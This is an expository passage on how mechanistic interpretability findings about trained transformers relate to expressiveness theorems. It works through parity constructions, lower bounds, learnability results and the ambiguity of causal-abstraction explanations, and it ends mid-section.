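# Turning mechanistic interpretability findings into general theorems about what transformers can compute

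## What circuits and expressiveness theorems are

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all large language models. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token at each position. Its predictions depend on its weights, which are numbers set during training, but it is possible to learn very little about how a transformer works by looking at its weights alone.

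Two fields study the computation inside transformers. Mechanistic interpretability examines one trained transformer and identifies a circuit, which is a subset of the model's components, with the connections between them, that carries out some task. Expressiveness theory sets training aside and proves which functions a type of transformer can compute with some choice of weights, and which it cannot compute with any. An interpretability result concerns a single set of weights on the inputs that researchers tested, while an expressiveness result usually covers inputs of every length. Turning an observed mechanism into a general theorem requires vocabulary from both fields.

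### One token's path through a transformer

Suppose a model trained on Python code receives the unfinished line `print("hello`, split into the tokens `print`, `("` and `hello`. At the last position, the model has to predict a double quote rather than a single quote.

The model first looks up a vector of $d$ numbers for each token and adds a second vector that depends on the token's position. The sum is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector kept at each position. Every later component reads the residual stream and adds its own output to it.

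Attention heads are the only components that move information between positions. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, define them in the standard way. From the residual stream $x_i$ at each position, a head computes a query $W_Q x_i$, a key $W_K x_i$ and a value $W_V x_i$. It scores each pair of positions by how well query and key match, turns the scores into weights that sum to one (the softmax function), and adds up the values with those weights:

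$$s_{ij} = \frac{(W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j)}{\sqrt{d_{\text{key}}}}, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \le i} e^{s_{ik}}}, \qquad \text{output}_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, W_V x_j$$

The restriction to $j \le i$ is the mask of a language model, which lets a position use itself and earlier tokens but not the later tokens that the model is supposed to predict. If the scores from `hello` are 0 for `print`, 2 for `("` and 0 for `hello` itself, softmax gives `("` a weight of about 0.79 and the others about 0.11 each, so most of what the head adds at `hello` comes from the opening quote.

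An MLP, a small network that works on each position separately, follows the attention heads. It computes $W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of the vector $\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 x + b_1)$ is a neuron. Many language models use a smoother function, GELU, instead of ReLU. The attention heads and the MLP together make one layer. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model that interpretability researchers often study, has 12 layers with 12 heads each.

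Transformers also contain layer normalisation, usually just before each attention or MLP block. It subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by $\sqrt{\text{variance} + \varepsilon}$ for a small constant $\varepsilon$, and rescales and shifts the result by learned amounts. An unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns the final residual stream into one score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary, and a final softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

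### Where a head reads and what it copies

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) bases its analysis on the fact that an attention head's four matrices act only in two pairs. The attention scores depend on the matrices only through the query-key product $W_{QK} = W_Q^{\top} W_K$, which determines which positions the head reads from. Given the attention weights $\alpha_{ij}$, what the head writes depends on the matrices only through the output-value product $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$, which determines what the head copies from those positions.

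Elhage and colleagues propose a thought experiment to justify treating the parts separately. They imagine running the model once to record all attention weights, then running it again with those weights frozen. In a model that has only attention layers, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the input tokens.

Because every component adds to the residual stream, the whole model can be multiplied out. For one attention layer without MLPs, with $x_j$ now standing for the embedding at position $j$, the logits at position $i$ are

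$$W_U x_i \;+\; \sum_{h}\sum_{j \le i} \alpha^{h}_{ij}\; W_U W^{h}_{OV}\, x_j$$

Each term is a path from an input token to the output. The direct path $W_U x_i$ passes through no head, so it can only reflect which token tends to follow the current one, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Each remaining term runs from an earlier token through one head.

The formula implies a limitation. Attention depends on the source and current tokens, while the effect on the prediction depends on the source and predicted tokens, and no part of a head handles all three at once. If a single head raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues often saw such errors in their trained one-layer models. A second layer adds paths through two heads in a row and, more usefully, allows the queries and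 keys of later heads to contain what earlier heads wrote. Induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it, depend on this second change.

The expansion is exact only for a simplified model without biases, layer normalisation or MLPs. Elhage and colleagues consider the first two omissions superficial but call the omission of MLPs a major weakness of the work. MLPs are not linear, so a path cannot be multiplied through them. The residual stream of a full model is still a sum of component outputs, however, so an experimenter can remove one component and observe the effect.

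### Circuit findings and their tests

A circuit finding is an empirical claim that a particular trained model uses a particular circuit to solve a particular task. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) gives an unusually small example. They trained language models on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero, so that each neuron had few connections. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. One of their 20 test tasks was to close a string with the right kind of quotation mark.

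The circuit has two steps. In the first MLP layer, one neuron is positive on both `("` and `('`, so it detects an opening quote. Another is positive on `("` and negative on `('`, so it records the type. In layer 10, one head uses the detector as its key and the type as its value. Because the last token supplies a constant positive query, the head attends to the opening quote wherever it is and copies its type to the last token, where it determines the prediction. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges, where a node is as small as one neuron or one channel of a head, and an edge is one nonzero weight.

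Researchers usually support such a claim with ablation, which means removing a component's output, or replacing it with something uninformative, and checking whether the behaviour survives. Gao and colleagues froze every node outside the circuit at its average value over the training data, and the model still did the task. When they ablated the circuit's nodes and left the rest of the network alone, performance collapsed. The circuit was therefore both sufficient and necessary for the task. This is a favourable case, since they worked out only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and ordinary dense models with a similar training loss needed circuits roughly 16 times larger.

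The value used to replace a head's output affects the results. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Setting a head's output to zero gave noisy results, perhaps because later components depend on its average value. They instead replaced the output with its average over sentences of the same form with three unrelated names. This average keeps the information that a name appears at a given position but erases which name it is.

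A more precise test swaps activations between inputs. Wang and colleagues ran the model on the original sentence but replaced one head's output, along chosen paths only, with its output on a sentence with other names. They then recomputed the later layers and measured how much the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" fell. This isolates the effect of one head on another, or on the model's output, whereas plain ablation disturbs everything downstream. Working backwards from the output, they found a circuit of 26 heads that detects the repeated name, steers attention away from it and copies the remaining name.

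Wang and colleagues also found a reason to distrust ablation. Some heads copy the name only after the experimenter ablates the heads that normally do so. A component can therefore perform a task alone in the intact model and still look dispensable when ablated. Their 26-head circuit failed the hardest test they set for it.

All of these tests use a finite sample of inputs, and a mechanism that works on the sample may fail on other inputs. For example, another circuit from Gao and colleagues determines whether a Python list is nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens. The average shrinks as the list grows, so the researchers predicted that the model would make errors on long lists, and it did.

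### What an expressiveness theorem states

Most theorems about transformers avoid the finite-sample problem by allowing inputs of any length $n$. Strobl, Merrill and colleagues (2023) explain in *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* that with a maximum length, every set of strings is finite, and many differences between easy and hard problems vanish. A typical theorem specifies a task defined at every length, often a yes-or-no question about a string, and limits on resources such as the number of layers and heads, the width $d$ and the number of bits per number. It then states that a property holds for some choice of weights or for every choice.

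To prove a claim about some weights, it is enough to write them down. Such a proof is a construction, and Yang, Watson and colleagues (2025), in *The Transformer Cookbook*, collect dozens of building blocks for them. One of the simplest, uniform averaging, nearly suffices to decide whether a string of bits has more 1s than 0s. Embed each 1 as the vector $(1, 0)$ and each 0 as $(-1, 0)$. Set $W_Q$ and $W_K$ to zero, so that all scores are equal and the head spreads its weight evenly. Choose $W_V$ and $W_O$ to copy the first number into the second slot. At the last position that slot then holds

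$$\frac{(\text{number of 1s}) - (\text{number of 0s})}{n}$$

which is positive exactly when the 1s are in the majority. An output layer that accepts on a positive value finishes the job, with one layer, one head and width two. The same weights serve every length, provided the arithmetic can tell $1/n$ from zero, which in fixed-point arithmetic takes on the order of $\log n$ bits.

A claim about all weights needs a different method, since nobody can try them all. The usual method is simulation, which means showing that a better-understood model of computation can reproduce the transformer's answer whatever its weights are. For transformers, that model is generally the Boolean circuit, a network of logic gates that shares only its name with the circuits in interpretability research. The depth of a Boolean circuit is the length of the longest chain of gates from input to output. Each circuit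 handles one input length, so a problem needs a family of circuits. Theorists normally require that a simple procedure generate the whole family, because otherwise the family could have the answers to undecidable problems built in, length by length.

Three classes of problems recur. In each, the number of gates may grow only polynomially with $n$.

- AC0 contains the problems that constant-depth circuits can solve with AND, OR and NOT gates that take any number of inputs. An example is checking that brackets balance when they never nest deeper than some fixed limit.
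- TC0 also allows majority gates, which output 1 when at least half of their inputs are 1. Comparing the number of 1s and 0s in a string is in TC0 and provably not in AC0.
- NC1 contains the problems that circuits of depth proportional to $\log n$ can solve with gates of at most two inputs. An example is deciding whether a long sequence of shuffles of five objects puts every object back in its place.

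AC0 is contained in TC0, which is contained in NC1. Most theorists believe NC1 is strictly larger than TC0, which would put the five-object problem outside TC0, but no one has proved this. NC1 is in turn contained in P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, even whether TC0 equals P was still an open question as of August 2026.

Whatever its weights, a transformer can solve only problems in TC0 if it has a constant number of layers, uses softmax attention, computes with on the order of $\log n$ bits, and answers without writing intermediate tokens. The proof replaces each operation in each layer with a small Boolean circuit and joins these circuits together. Because the number of layers is constant, the combined circuit also has constant depth. It needs majority gates because attention averages $n$ numbers.

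The literature uses "lower bound" in two opposite ways. Strobl and colleagues mean a lower bound on the power of transformers, which is proved by constructing a transformer that computes a given function. In this report, it means a lower bound on resources, which is a proof that no choice of weights computes a function unless the number of layers, number of heads, width or precision reaches some minimum.

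### The choices behind every theorem

Theorems can define "transformer" in many different ways. Strobl and colleagues made a checklist of how these definitions vary, and the table compares its main items with common practice in language models.

| Choice | Options in theorems | Common practice |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | softmax; hard attention, with all weight on one top-scoring position (leftmost or rightmost) or shared equally among those that tie | softmax |
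| Masking | none; current and earlier positions only; current and later positions only | current and earlier positions |
| Precision | unlimited; on the order of $\log n$ bits; a fixed number of bits | a fixed number of bits |
| Position encoding | none; simple functions such as $i/n$, $1/i$ or $(-1)^i$; sines and cosines; arbitrary functions | several competing methods |
| Layer normalisation | omitted; before or after each block; $\varepsilon$ zero or positive | included, with $\varepsilon$ positive |
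| Output | yes or no; a distribution over next tokens | a distribution over next tokens |
| Intermediate tokens before the answer | none; a number that grows with $n$; unlimited | often many |
| Dependence on input length | same weights at all lengths; weights, or even the width, that change with the maximum length | same weights at all lengths |

The detail in the last row is easy to overlook when reading a theorem. If a construction uses different weights for each maximum length, training would have to produce a new model every time the limit rose. Yang and colleagues allow such constructions in their collection, but ask for a statement of how the number of parameters grows and how hard the weights are to compute for each one.

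## Four kinds of claim about a transformer, tested on parity

To say that a transformer "can" or "cannot" do something may mean at least four different things:

- A, a circuit finding: this trained model uses this mechanism on these inputs.
- B, expressibility: some choice of weights computes the function at every input length.
- C, a lower bound: no choice of weights within a given budget of layers, heads, width or precision computes it.
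- D, learnability: training reliably reaches weights that compute it.

The open problem is when evidence for A can be turned into a proof of B or C. Parity, the question of whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones, is a good test case because there are results that bear on all four claims. It is also an extreme case, since flipping any single bit changes the answer.

### Which claims support which

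*A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) mentions earlier work in which transformers learned parity by a shortcut, with the MLP memorising which numbers are even. Suppose researchers find such a circuit in a model trained on strings of up to 25 bits. A head counts the ones, and the MLP has memorised whether each count from 0 to 25 is odd. This circuit finding doesn't settle expressibility, because the evidence doesn't cover strings with more than 25 ones.

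The mechanism in this example works only up to a limited number of ones. The MLP's output has to change sign each time the count rises by one. If the count is its only input, a ReLU network with one hidden layer of $h$ neurons has a graph with at most $h+1$ straight pieces. Each piece crosses zero at most once, so the output can change sign at most $h+1$ times. With 100 neurons, the circuit cannot handle more than 101 ones.

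So A gives B only if researchers can state the mechanism for inputs of every length and prove that its errors stay too small to change the answer. In softmax attention, these errors can grow with length. If a head scores the right position 7 points above every other position, the other positions together receive 0.8% of the attention weight on 10 tokens and 48% on 1,000. A proof would have to show either that the score gap grows with length or that later layers tolerate the misplaced attention.

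The step from A to B extends the claim from finite to unbounded length, and also from average to exact correctness. B allows no failures, but a test on 10,000 random strings will usually miss a failure that affects one string in a million. The step also moves from real to idealised weights. A proof usually simplifies the trained model, for example by using exact zeros or hard attention. It therefore establishes B for a model that resembles the trained one, and experiments are needed to determine how close the resemblance is.

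A never proves C, because trained models are only examples, however many there are. Even a thousand trained models that failed at parity would not prove C, since the training may have caused the failures. But C does constrain every A. If no one-layer transformer computes parity at every length, then any one-layer circuit for parity must fail at some length, however well it did in ablation tests. It may fail only on long inputs, though. The counting circuit above needs just one layer and is correct up to 25 bits, which is compatible with a lower bound for fixed width and growing length.

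D implies B, because training can only reach weights that exist. D does not establish which mechanism the trained model uses. B does not imply D, and parity is the standard counterexample.

### One flipped bit moves attention by about 1/n

*Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (Hahn, 2020) gave an early reason to expect that transformers would have difficulty computing parity. If a head spreads its attention evenly over $n$ bits and averages them, flipping one bit changes the average by $1/n$, which is 0.1 for $n = 10$ and 0.001 for $n = 1{,}000$.

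Even when attention is uneven, no position can receive more than $e^{2}/n$ of the attention weight if all scores lie between $-1$ and $1$. This limit is 0.74 for 10 bits, so one bit can still dominate, but only 0.0074 for 1,000 bits. Later layers can magnify the effect of flipping a bit, but with fixed model weights they do so by at most a constant factor. Flipping one bit therefore changes the output at every other position by at most $C/n$ for some constant $C$.

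*Theory of Neural Language Models*, a report by Barcelo, Chiang and colleagues on a July 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, lists the assumptions this argument needs. Attention must use softmax, position encodings must stay bounded, and the functions applied at each position must be Lipschitz, meaning that they cannot stretch differences by more than a fixed factor. If the outputs for "yes" and "no" must also differ by some minimum gap, such a transformer can solve only trivial problems. For example, with $C = 100$ and a gap of 1, flipping one bit cannot change the answer on strings longer than 100 bits. Flipping bits one at a time can turn any string into any other of the same length, so the model must give the same answer for all strings of a given length above 100.

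Without the required gap, this argument is much weaker. The majority construction in the previous section produces outputs as small as $1/n$ and still gets the sign right at every length. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) points out another problem. The $1/n$ bound also suggests that transformers should struggle with FIRST, the task of reporting the first bit of a string, but they learn it well.

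### Weights that compute parity

In *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, Chiang and Cholak (2022) wrote down weights for a two-layer softmax transformer that computes parity by lookup. If the string contains $k$ ones, the model finds position $k$ and checks whether that position is even or odd.

Position 0 holds a start token, and $n$ is the total number of tokens. The encoding of position $i$ contains $i/n$ and $(-1)^i$.

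1. In the first layer, heads with uniform attention give every position the values $k/n$ and $1/n$.
2. The first MLP computes
$$\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\tfrac{k-i+1}{n}\right) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\tfrac{k-i}{n}\right) + \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\tfrac{k-i-1}{n}\right),$$
which equals $1/n$ at position $k$ and zero everywhere else.
3. In the second layer, one head favours even positions and another favours odd positions. Subtracting their outputs gives a positive number if $k$ is even and a negative one if $k$ is odd.

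The sign is always right, but the signal is only about $1/n^2$, or one millionth for 1,000 tokens, because a value of $1/n$ gets an attention weight of about $1/n$. Layer normalisation can rescale any nonzero signal to a fixed size if its constant $\varepsilon$ is zero. This lets the construction avoid Hahn's bound, because layer normalisation with $\varepsilon = 0$ is not Lipschitz. With a typical $\varepsilon$ of 0.00001, the signal would stay tiny.

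Other researchers have since looked for constructions with more realistic assumptions. In *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026) review the earlier ones and add their own. The earlier ones include a three-layer transformer by Kozachinskiy and Steifer (2025) and one from the cookbook by Yang and colleagues.

| Construction | Layers | Main departures from common practice |
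|---|---|---|
| Chiang and Cholak | 2 | position encoding $i/n$, which depends on the input length; $\varepsilon = 0$ |
| Kozachinskiy and Steifer | 3 | no masking; position encoding with no stated limit on its growth |
| Yang and colleagues | 2 | hard attention; $\varepsilon = 0$ |
| Kozachinskiy and colleagues | 4 | position encoding that grows polynomially |

The four-layer version uses softmax attention, has no layer normalisation and works with or without masking. It also looks up position $k$, but it has to work harder to find it. Assume first that there is at least one 1 and that ones make up only a small fraction of the string. A head gives each 1 a weight of 1 and each 0 a weight of $\alpha/n$, for a small constant $\alpha$. From this the model obtains

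$$\gamma = \frac{10}{1+\rho}, \qquad \rho = \alpha\left(\frac{1}{k} - \frac{1}{n}\right),$$

a number between 5 and 10 that encodes $k$. For large $k$, neighbouring counts give almost the same $\gamma$, so the next layer magnifies the differences. It averages the numbers $i^{10}$ with weights proportional to $i^{\gamma}$, which gives roughly $n^{10}\,(11+\rho)/(21+11\rho)$. The layer after that uses the result to build attention scores that peak at position $k$, above every other score by an amount of order $n^6$. Almost all the attention then falls on position $k$, and the head reads off $(-1)^k$.

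An extra layer at the start removes the assumption about the number of ones. It splits the input into a fixed number of interleaved strings, each with few ones. Separate heads can then compute the parities of these strings in parallel, and the last MLP can combine them.

Hahn's bound doesn't apply to this construction because its position encodings are unbounded. They contain $i^{10}$, which is $10^{30}$ at position 1,000. Kozachinskiy and colleagues regard polynomial growth as practical for inputs of realistic length, and it is an improvement on earlier assumptions. The construction proves B, but it is very unlike anything researchers have found in a trained model and offers no evidence for A.

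### Why one layer is not enough

Kozachinskiy and colleagues also settled a question about C by proving that no one-layer transformer computes parity. Their proof uses average sensitivity, which is the number of bits whose flip would change the answer, averaged over all strings of a given length. Parity on $n$ bits has an average sensitivity of $n$, the maximum. For majority it is of order $\sqrt{n}$, or about 25 on 1,000 bits, because most strings are not close to a tie.

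The proof shows that a one-layer transformer has an average sensitivity of at most about $\sqrt{n}$, up to logarithmic factors:

1. The answer comes from the last position, so only the attention from that position matters. If we fix the last bit, each term in the softmax sums depends on one input bit. The output of each head is therefore a ratio of linear functions of the bits.
2. The rest of the model combines these ratios by the same arithmetic at every length. The Tarski–Seidenberg theorem, a classical result about formulas over the real numbers, reduces that arithmetic to a fixed number of tests of whether some polynomial in the bits is positive, negative or zero. The degrees of the polynomials do not grow with $n$.
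3. A theorem by Kane (2014) implies that, on average, each test changes its outcome for at most about $\sqrt{n}$ of the $n$ possible flips. A fixed number of tests cannot get from there to $n$.

This lower bound holds even with infinite precision and any position encoding, including encodings that depend on $n$. It also holds for any number of heads and any width, provided they stay fixed as the input grows. The model in the proof has no layer normalisation, however, so the theorem does not directly cover one-layer transformers that use it. The theorem also does not explain why models with many layers have trouble with parity, since the constructions above show that two layers can be enough.

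### Why training avoids these weights

Chiang and Cholak found that training did not reach a solution like their construction, and that a small change to one of the construction's parameters greatly increased the loss. Hahn and Rofin proved that small parameter changes must have a similar effect on any transformer with high average sensitivity, whichever mechanism it uses.

They first show that to compute a highly sensitive function on long inputs, a transformer needs either large weights or a large "blowup" from layer normalisation, meaning that it divides by a very small standard deviation somewhere. With the weights held fixed, the average squared blowup for parity has to grow almost as fast as $\sqrt{n}$. But a vector has a very small standard deviation only if its entries are nearly equal, and a small random change to the weights is likely to break that near-equality.

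Hahn and Rofin measure this brittleness by sharpness, the average squared change in the output after a small random nudge to all the weights. For a sufficiently wide transformer that computes parity with outputs of $+1$ and $-1$, sharpness approaches at least 1, up to a term that shrinks exponentially with width. This holds however small the nudge, provided the inputs are long enough. A model that always outputs 0 also has a squared error of 1, so the nudge may leave very little of the solution.

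Hahn and Rofin's experiments are consistent with this. They trained transformers on parity, majority, FIRST and the mean of the bits, at lengths from 4 to 30, with 10 random starts for each combination. Sharpness rose steadily with length for parity, but was orders of magnitude lower and hardly rose for the other functions. In 39 runs that learned parity on 25 bits, sharpness jumped at the same moment the loss suddenly fell. So training can find parity at a fixed, modest length, but we can't tell from these runs how often it does, because Hahn and Rofin discarded the runs that failed to converge.

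Intermediate steps remove the difficulty. If the model writes down the parity of the first bit, then of the first two, and so on, each new answer depends only on the previous answer and one new bit. Hahn and Rofin found low sharpness for this version even at lengths of around 300.

The theorem describes the landscape around a solution and leaves open the path that training takes through it. It also covers only models without masking. Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, approach the same problem by asking how much of the space of weights computes a given function. They look at strings of sensitivity zero, on which no single flip changes the answer. Parity has no such strings. Kövér and colleagues proved that if one draws the weights of a transformer with width $D$ and $L$ layers at random from a bounded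 region, then with probability 1 it has at least

$$N^{\frac{D-1}{2L}-5}$$

strings of sensitivity zero at every sufficiently large length $N$. The weights that compute parity at all lengths with a fixed margin therefore have zero volume, even with $\varepsilon = 0$.

"Sufficiently large" is an important condition here. With the width of 4,096 and the 32 layers of LLaMA 7B, a language model from Meta, the formula gives about $N^{59}$ strings. Only $2^N$ strings exist, and $N^{59}$ exceeds that number until $N$ passes roughly 530, so the theorem cannot take effect at shorter lengths. The theorem also rules out FIRST, since flipping the first bit always changes the answer, yet Kövér and colleagues' transformers learned FIRST reliably at moderate lengths. With $\varepsilon > 0$, as in real models, their results rule out every non-constant function on long enough inputs.

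Kövér and colleagues call functions like parity "provably unlearnable", which seems too strong because their proof concerns random weights, not trained ones. They argue that initialisation strongly constrains what training can reach, and in their experiments the bias towards low sensitivity persisted after training. This is good evidence against D, but it doesn't prove D false for any actual training procedure.

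The most recent experiments make parity look even harder. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) trained four-layer transformers with masking on 65,536 examples of 8-bit parity. There are only 256 strings of 8 bits, but training accuracy was between 49.7% and 59.1% across five runs. Altabaa and colleagues conclude that the main barrier is optimisation, since expressiveness can hardly be the problem at that length.

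This result does not contradict Hahn and Rofin's 39 successful runs on 25 bits, because the two groups used different masking and position encodings, and Hahn and Rofin kept only the runs that succeeded. Together, the results show that a claim of type D means little unless it specifies the architecture and the training procedure.

### How researchers describe the gap, and whether to close it

At the end of their August 2026 survey, Kolaitis and Sengupta describe relating expressiveness results to the behaviour of real trained models as a central challenge. They want worst-case analysis to lead to a clearer understanding of where transformers succeed and why.

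At Dagstuhl, where most participants were theorists, the working group on interpretability described circuits as local explanations, specific to individual prompts. Researchers typically check a circuit's faithfulness on prompts that closely resemble the original, often built from the same template. The group discussed how to formalise such explanations and what would make them meaningful overall. It also considered going straight from a model to a general description, since existing proofs show how to convert some idealised transformers into finite automata. However, the automaton grows super-exponentially with the precision and the number of layers, so it would be too large for anyone to read.

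The working group on learnability discussed an example in which B and D differ even though the tasks are not highly sensitive. One task was to copy a string, and the other was to produce strings of doubled symbols, such as "aabbcc". Transformers learned each task easily. When training mixed the two, copying took about eight times as long to learn, although the participants could sketch a simple transformer that does both.

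There is a reasonable case against making general theorems the goal. People who want to know whether a particular model is reliable care how that model behaves on inputs of realistic length, and theorems can mislead them about this. Altabaa and colleagues compared the predictions of seven theories with how well small transformers learned 19 tasks. The assumption that transformers can do whatever lies in TC0 was right for 10 tasks. The best theory, based on C-RASP, a programming language in which positions share information only by counting, was right for 16. For pretrained language models answering without intermediate reasoning, the two theories were right for 4 and 12 of 17 tasks, respectively. These models also failed at majority on longer inputs, although small transformers learn majority easily. Testing the models directly would have been more informative than most of the theories.

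The case is weaker against lower bounds than against other theorems. Altabaa and colleagues found that predictions of difficulty were much more accurate than predictions of ease, as one would expect if B does not give D. Lower bounds also have a practical use, according to another Dagstuhl working group, because they can keep engineers from spending time on systems that cannot work. But a correct prediction of difficulty may rest on the wrong explanation. Under several of the seven theories, parity is hard because idealised transformers cannot express it, whereas the transformers in the experiment failed on strings short enough to memorise.

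## When a circuit claim is precise enough to generalise

Researchers must state a trained model's mechanism exactly before they can extend it to inputs of every length. They usually summarise it as "the model implements algorithm X", which doesn't specify the intermediate steps. Two networks can give the same answer on every input and still compute it differently, so the statement has to cover those steps too. That requires a rule for deciding when a pattern of numbers inside a network counts as a step of the algorithm.

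### Causal abstraction on a sum of three numbers

One such rule is causal abstraction. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, treat the network and the algorithm as two causal models, meaning sets of variables with a mechanism that computes each variable from others. An intervention overrides some of these mechanisms, for example by fixing a variable at a chosen value. Write $L$ for the network, $H$ for the algorithm and Solve for the values that all the variables end up with. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if there is a map $\tau$ from network states to algorithm states, and a map $\omega$ from interventions on the network to interventions on the algorithm, such that

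$$\tau(\mathrm{Solve}(L_I)) = \mathrm{Solve}(H_{\omega(I)})$$

for every intervention $I$ that $\omega$ covers. In other words, intervening on the network and translating the result gives the same state as translating the intervention and running the algorithm.

Suppose the algorithm adds $a$, $b$ and $c$ in two steps, first $S = a + b$ and then $S + c$. Suppose also that a network has two hidden neurons with the values $a + b$ and $c$, and outputs their sum. To test whether the network matches the algorithm, we run both on the input $(1, 2, 3)$, but give $S$ and the first neuron the values they have on another input, $(4, 6, 5)$. Both values are 10, so the algorithm and the network both output $10 + 3 = 13$. Geiger and colleagues call this swap an interchange intervention. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps on which the network's output agrees with the algorithm's.

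A network with the hidden values $a$ and $b + c$ also adds correctly, but it fails this test. Swapping the first neuron gives 9, swapping the second gives 12, and swapping both gives 15. No map from the hidden values to $S$ can fix this, because the inputs $(1, 2, 3)$ and $(1, 3, 2)$ produce the same hidden values but different values of $S$. The claim that this network first adds $a$ and $b$ is therefore false, but nobody could tell from its outputs alone.

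Geiger and colleagues also define a stricter relation, constructive abstraction, in which each variable of the algorithm has its own group of neurons and no two groups overlap. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains that the definition adds this condition because agreement under interventions does not determine where the network represents each variable. But a network may spread one variable over many neurons, so researchers often rotate the hidden vector, swap some of the new coordinates and rotate back. A method called distributed alignment search finds a suitable rotation by gradient descent.

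Allowing rotations makes the test more permissive than it looks. A network can copy $a$, $b$ and $c$ in its hidden layer and add all three at once in its output layer. If we swap the part of its hidden vector that lies along the direction $(1, 1, 0)$, the sum of the first two entries becomes 10, the third stays at 3, and the output is 13, so this network passes as well. It also passes for algorithms that start with $b + c$ or $a + c$, using the directions $(0, 1, 1)$ and $(1, 0, 1)$ respectively, so by this definition it implements all three algorithms.

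### Thousands of explanations for one XOR network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found the same ambiguity in trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example is an MLP with two hidden layers of three neurons each, trained to compute XOR (whether exactly one of two bits is 1).

They first ran each subnetwork alone and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each of the 85, they listed the ways to read its neurons as logic gates that fit the activations, and found 535.8 on average, or about 45,500 in total. They then worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms that build XOR from simpler gates and searching for groups of neurons that behaved like those gates under interchange interventions. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

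As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

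These counts overstate the disagreement, because two subnetworks that differ by a single connection count as two explanations, but the perfect scores for two different algorithms are harder to dismiss. Language models may behave differently from toy MLPs, but Méloux and colleagues reasonably ask anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale to show why it would.

The ambiguity mainly affects predictions about the trained model, since an expressibility theorem can use any of the 85 subnetworks as its construction. XOR has only four inputs, so all correct algorithms for it agree everywhere. But on strings of unlimited length, two algorithms can agree up to 25 bits and differ at 26. If the model uses one of them, a proof that the other works at every length doesn't show how the model will behave on longer strings.

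Méloux and colleagues mention a more relaxed view, that several explanations can coexist as long as each is useful for prediction and control. Physicists, for example, use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics. But those formulations give the same predictions for every experiment, while two explanations of a circuit may agree only on the inputs someone has tested.

### A flexible enough map fits any algorithm

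Causal abstraction does not require the map to be a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, considered arbitrary invertible maps of each layer and proved that any algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of any network that solves the task. They count only interventions whose values arise from actual inputs, which is also what researchers test in practice. The theorem has four further assumptions:

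- The possible inputs are countable, as finite strings are.
- No hidden layer merges two different inputs.
- In every layer, each possible output has some hidden state that produces it.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.

These assumptions suggest how such a map can work. Since each hidden state comes from only one input, the map can recover the input, carry out the algorithm's steps itself and store the results in chosen coordinates. After a swap, the inverse map can look up the answer that the algorithm would give and return a hidden state that makes the network produce it. The theorem doesn't apply to the adding network with the hidden values $a$ and $b + c$, because its hidden layer gives $(1, 2, 3)$ and $(1, 3, 2)$ the same hidden state.

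Sutter and colleagues showed that gradient descent can find such maps. They used the task from Wang and colleagues in which a model must complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. Their algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. They tested it on Pythia, a family of open language models, using models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. With a non-linear map, interchange accuracy was near perfect even for models with random weights, which cannot do the task. With a linear map, it approached that level only in a fully trained model, and it rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy on the task.

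An obvious reply is to allow only linear maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) gives this some support, reporting no known case of a pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable non-linearly. But small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do represent variables this way, and the lack of examples in language models is weaker evidence than it seems because most researchers have searched with linear maps.

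Another reply is to require that the map work on new inputs. The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that a map fitted to some inputs will work on others. When Sutter and colleagues trained a non-linear map on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low. This requirement seems to be the better safeguard for proving a general theorem, because a map that fails on new names is unlikely to work for inputs of every length.

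Linear maps can also produce false matches. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine an English language model with an added neuron that records the gender of a sentence's subject. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect the output. Another direction in the same layer controls whether the next verb is singular or plural.

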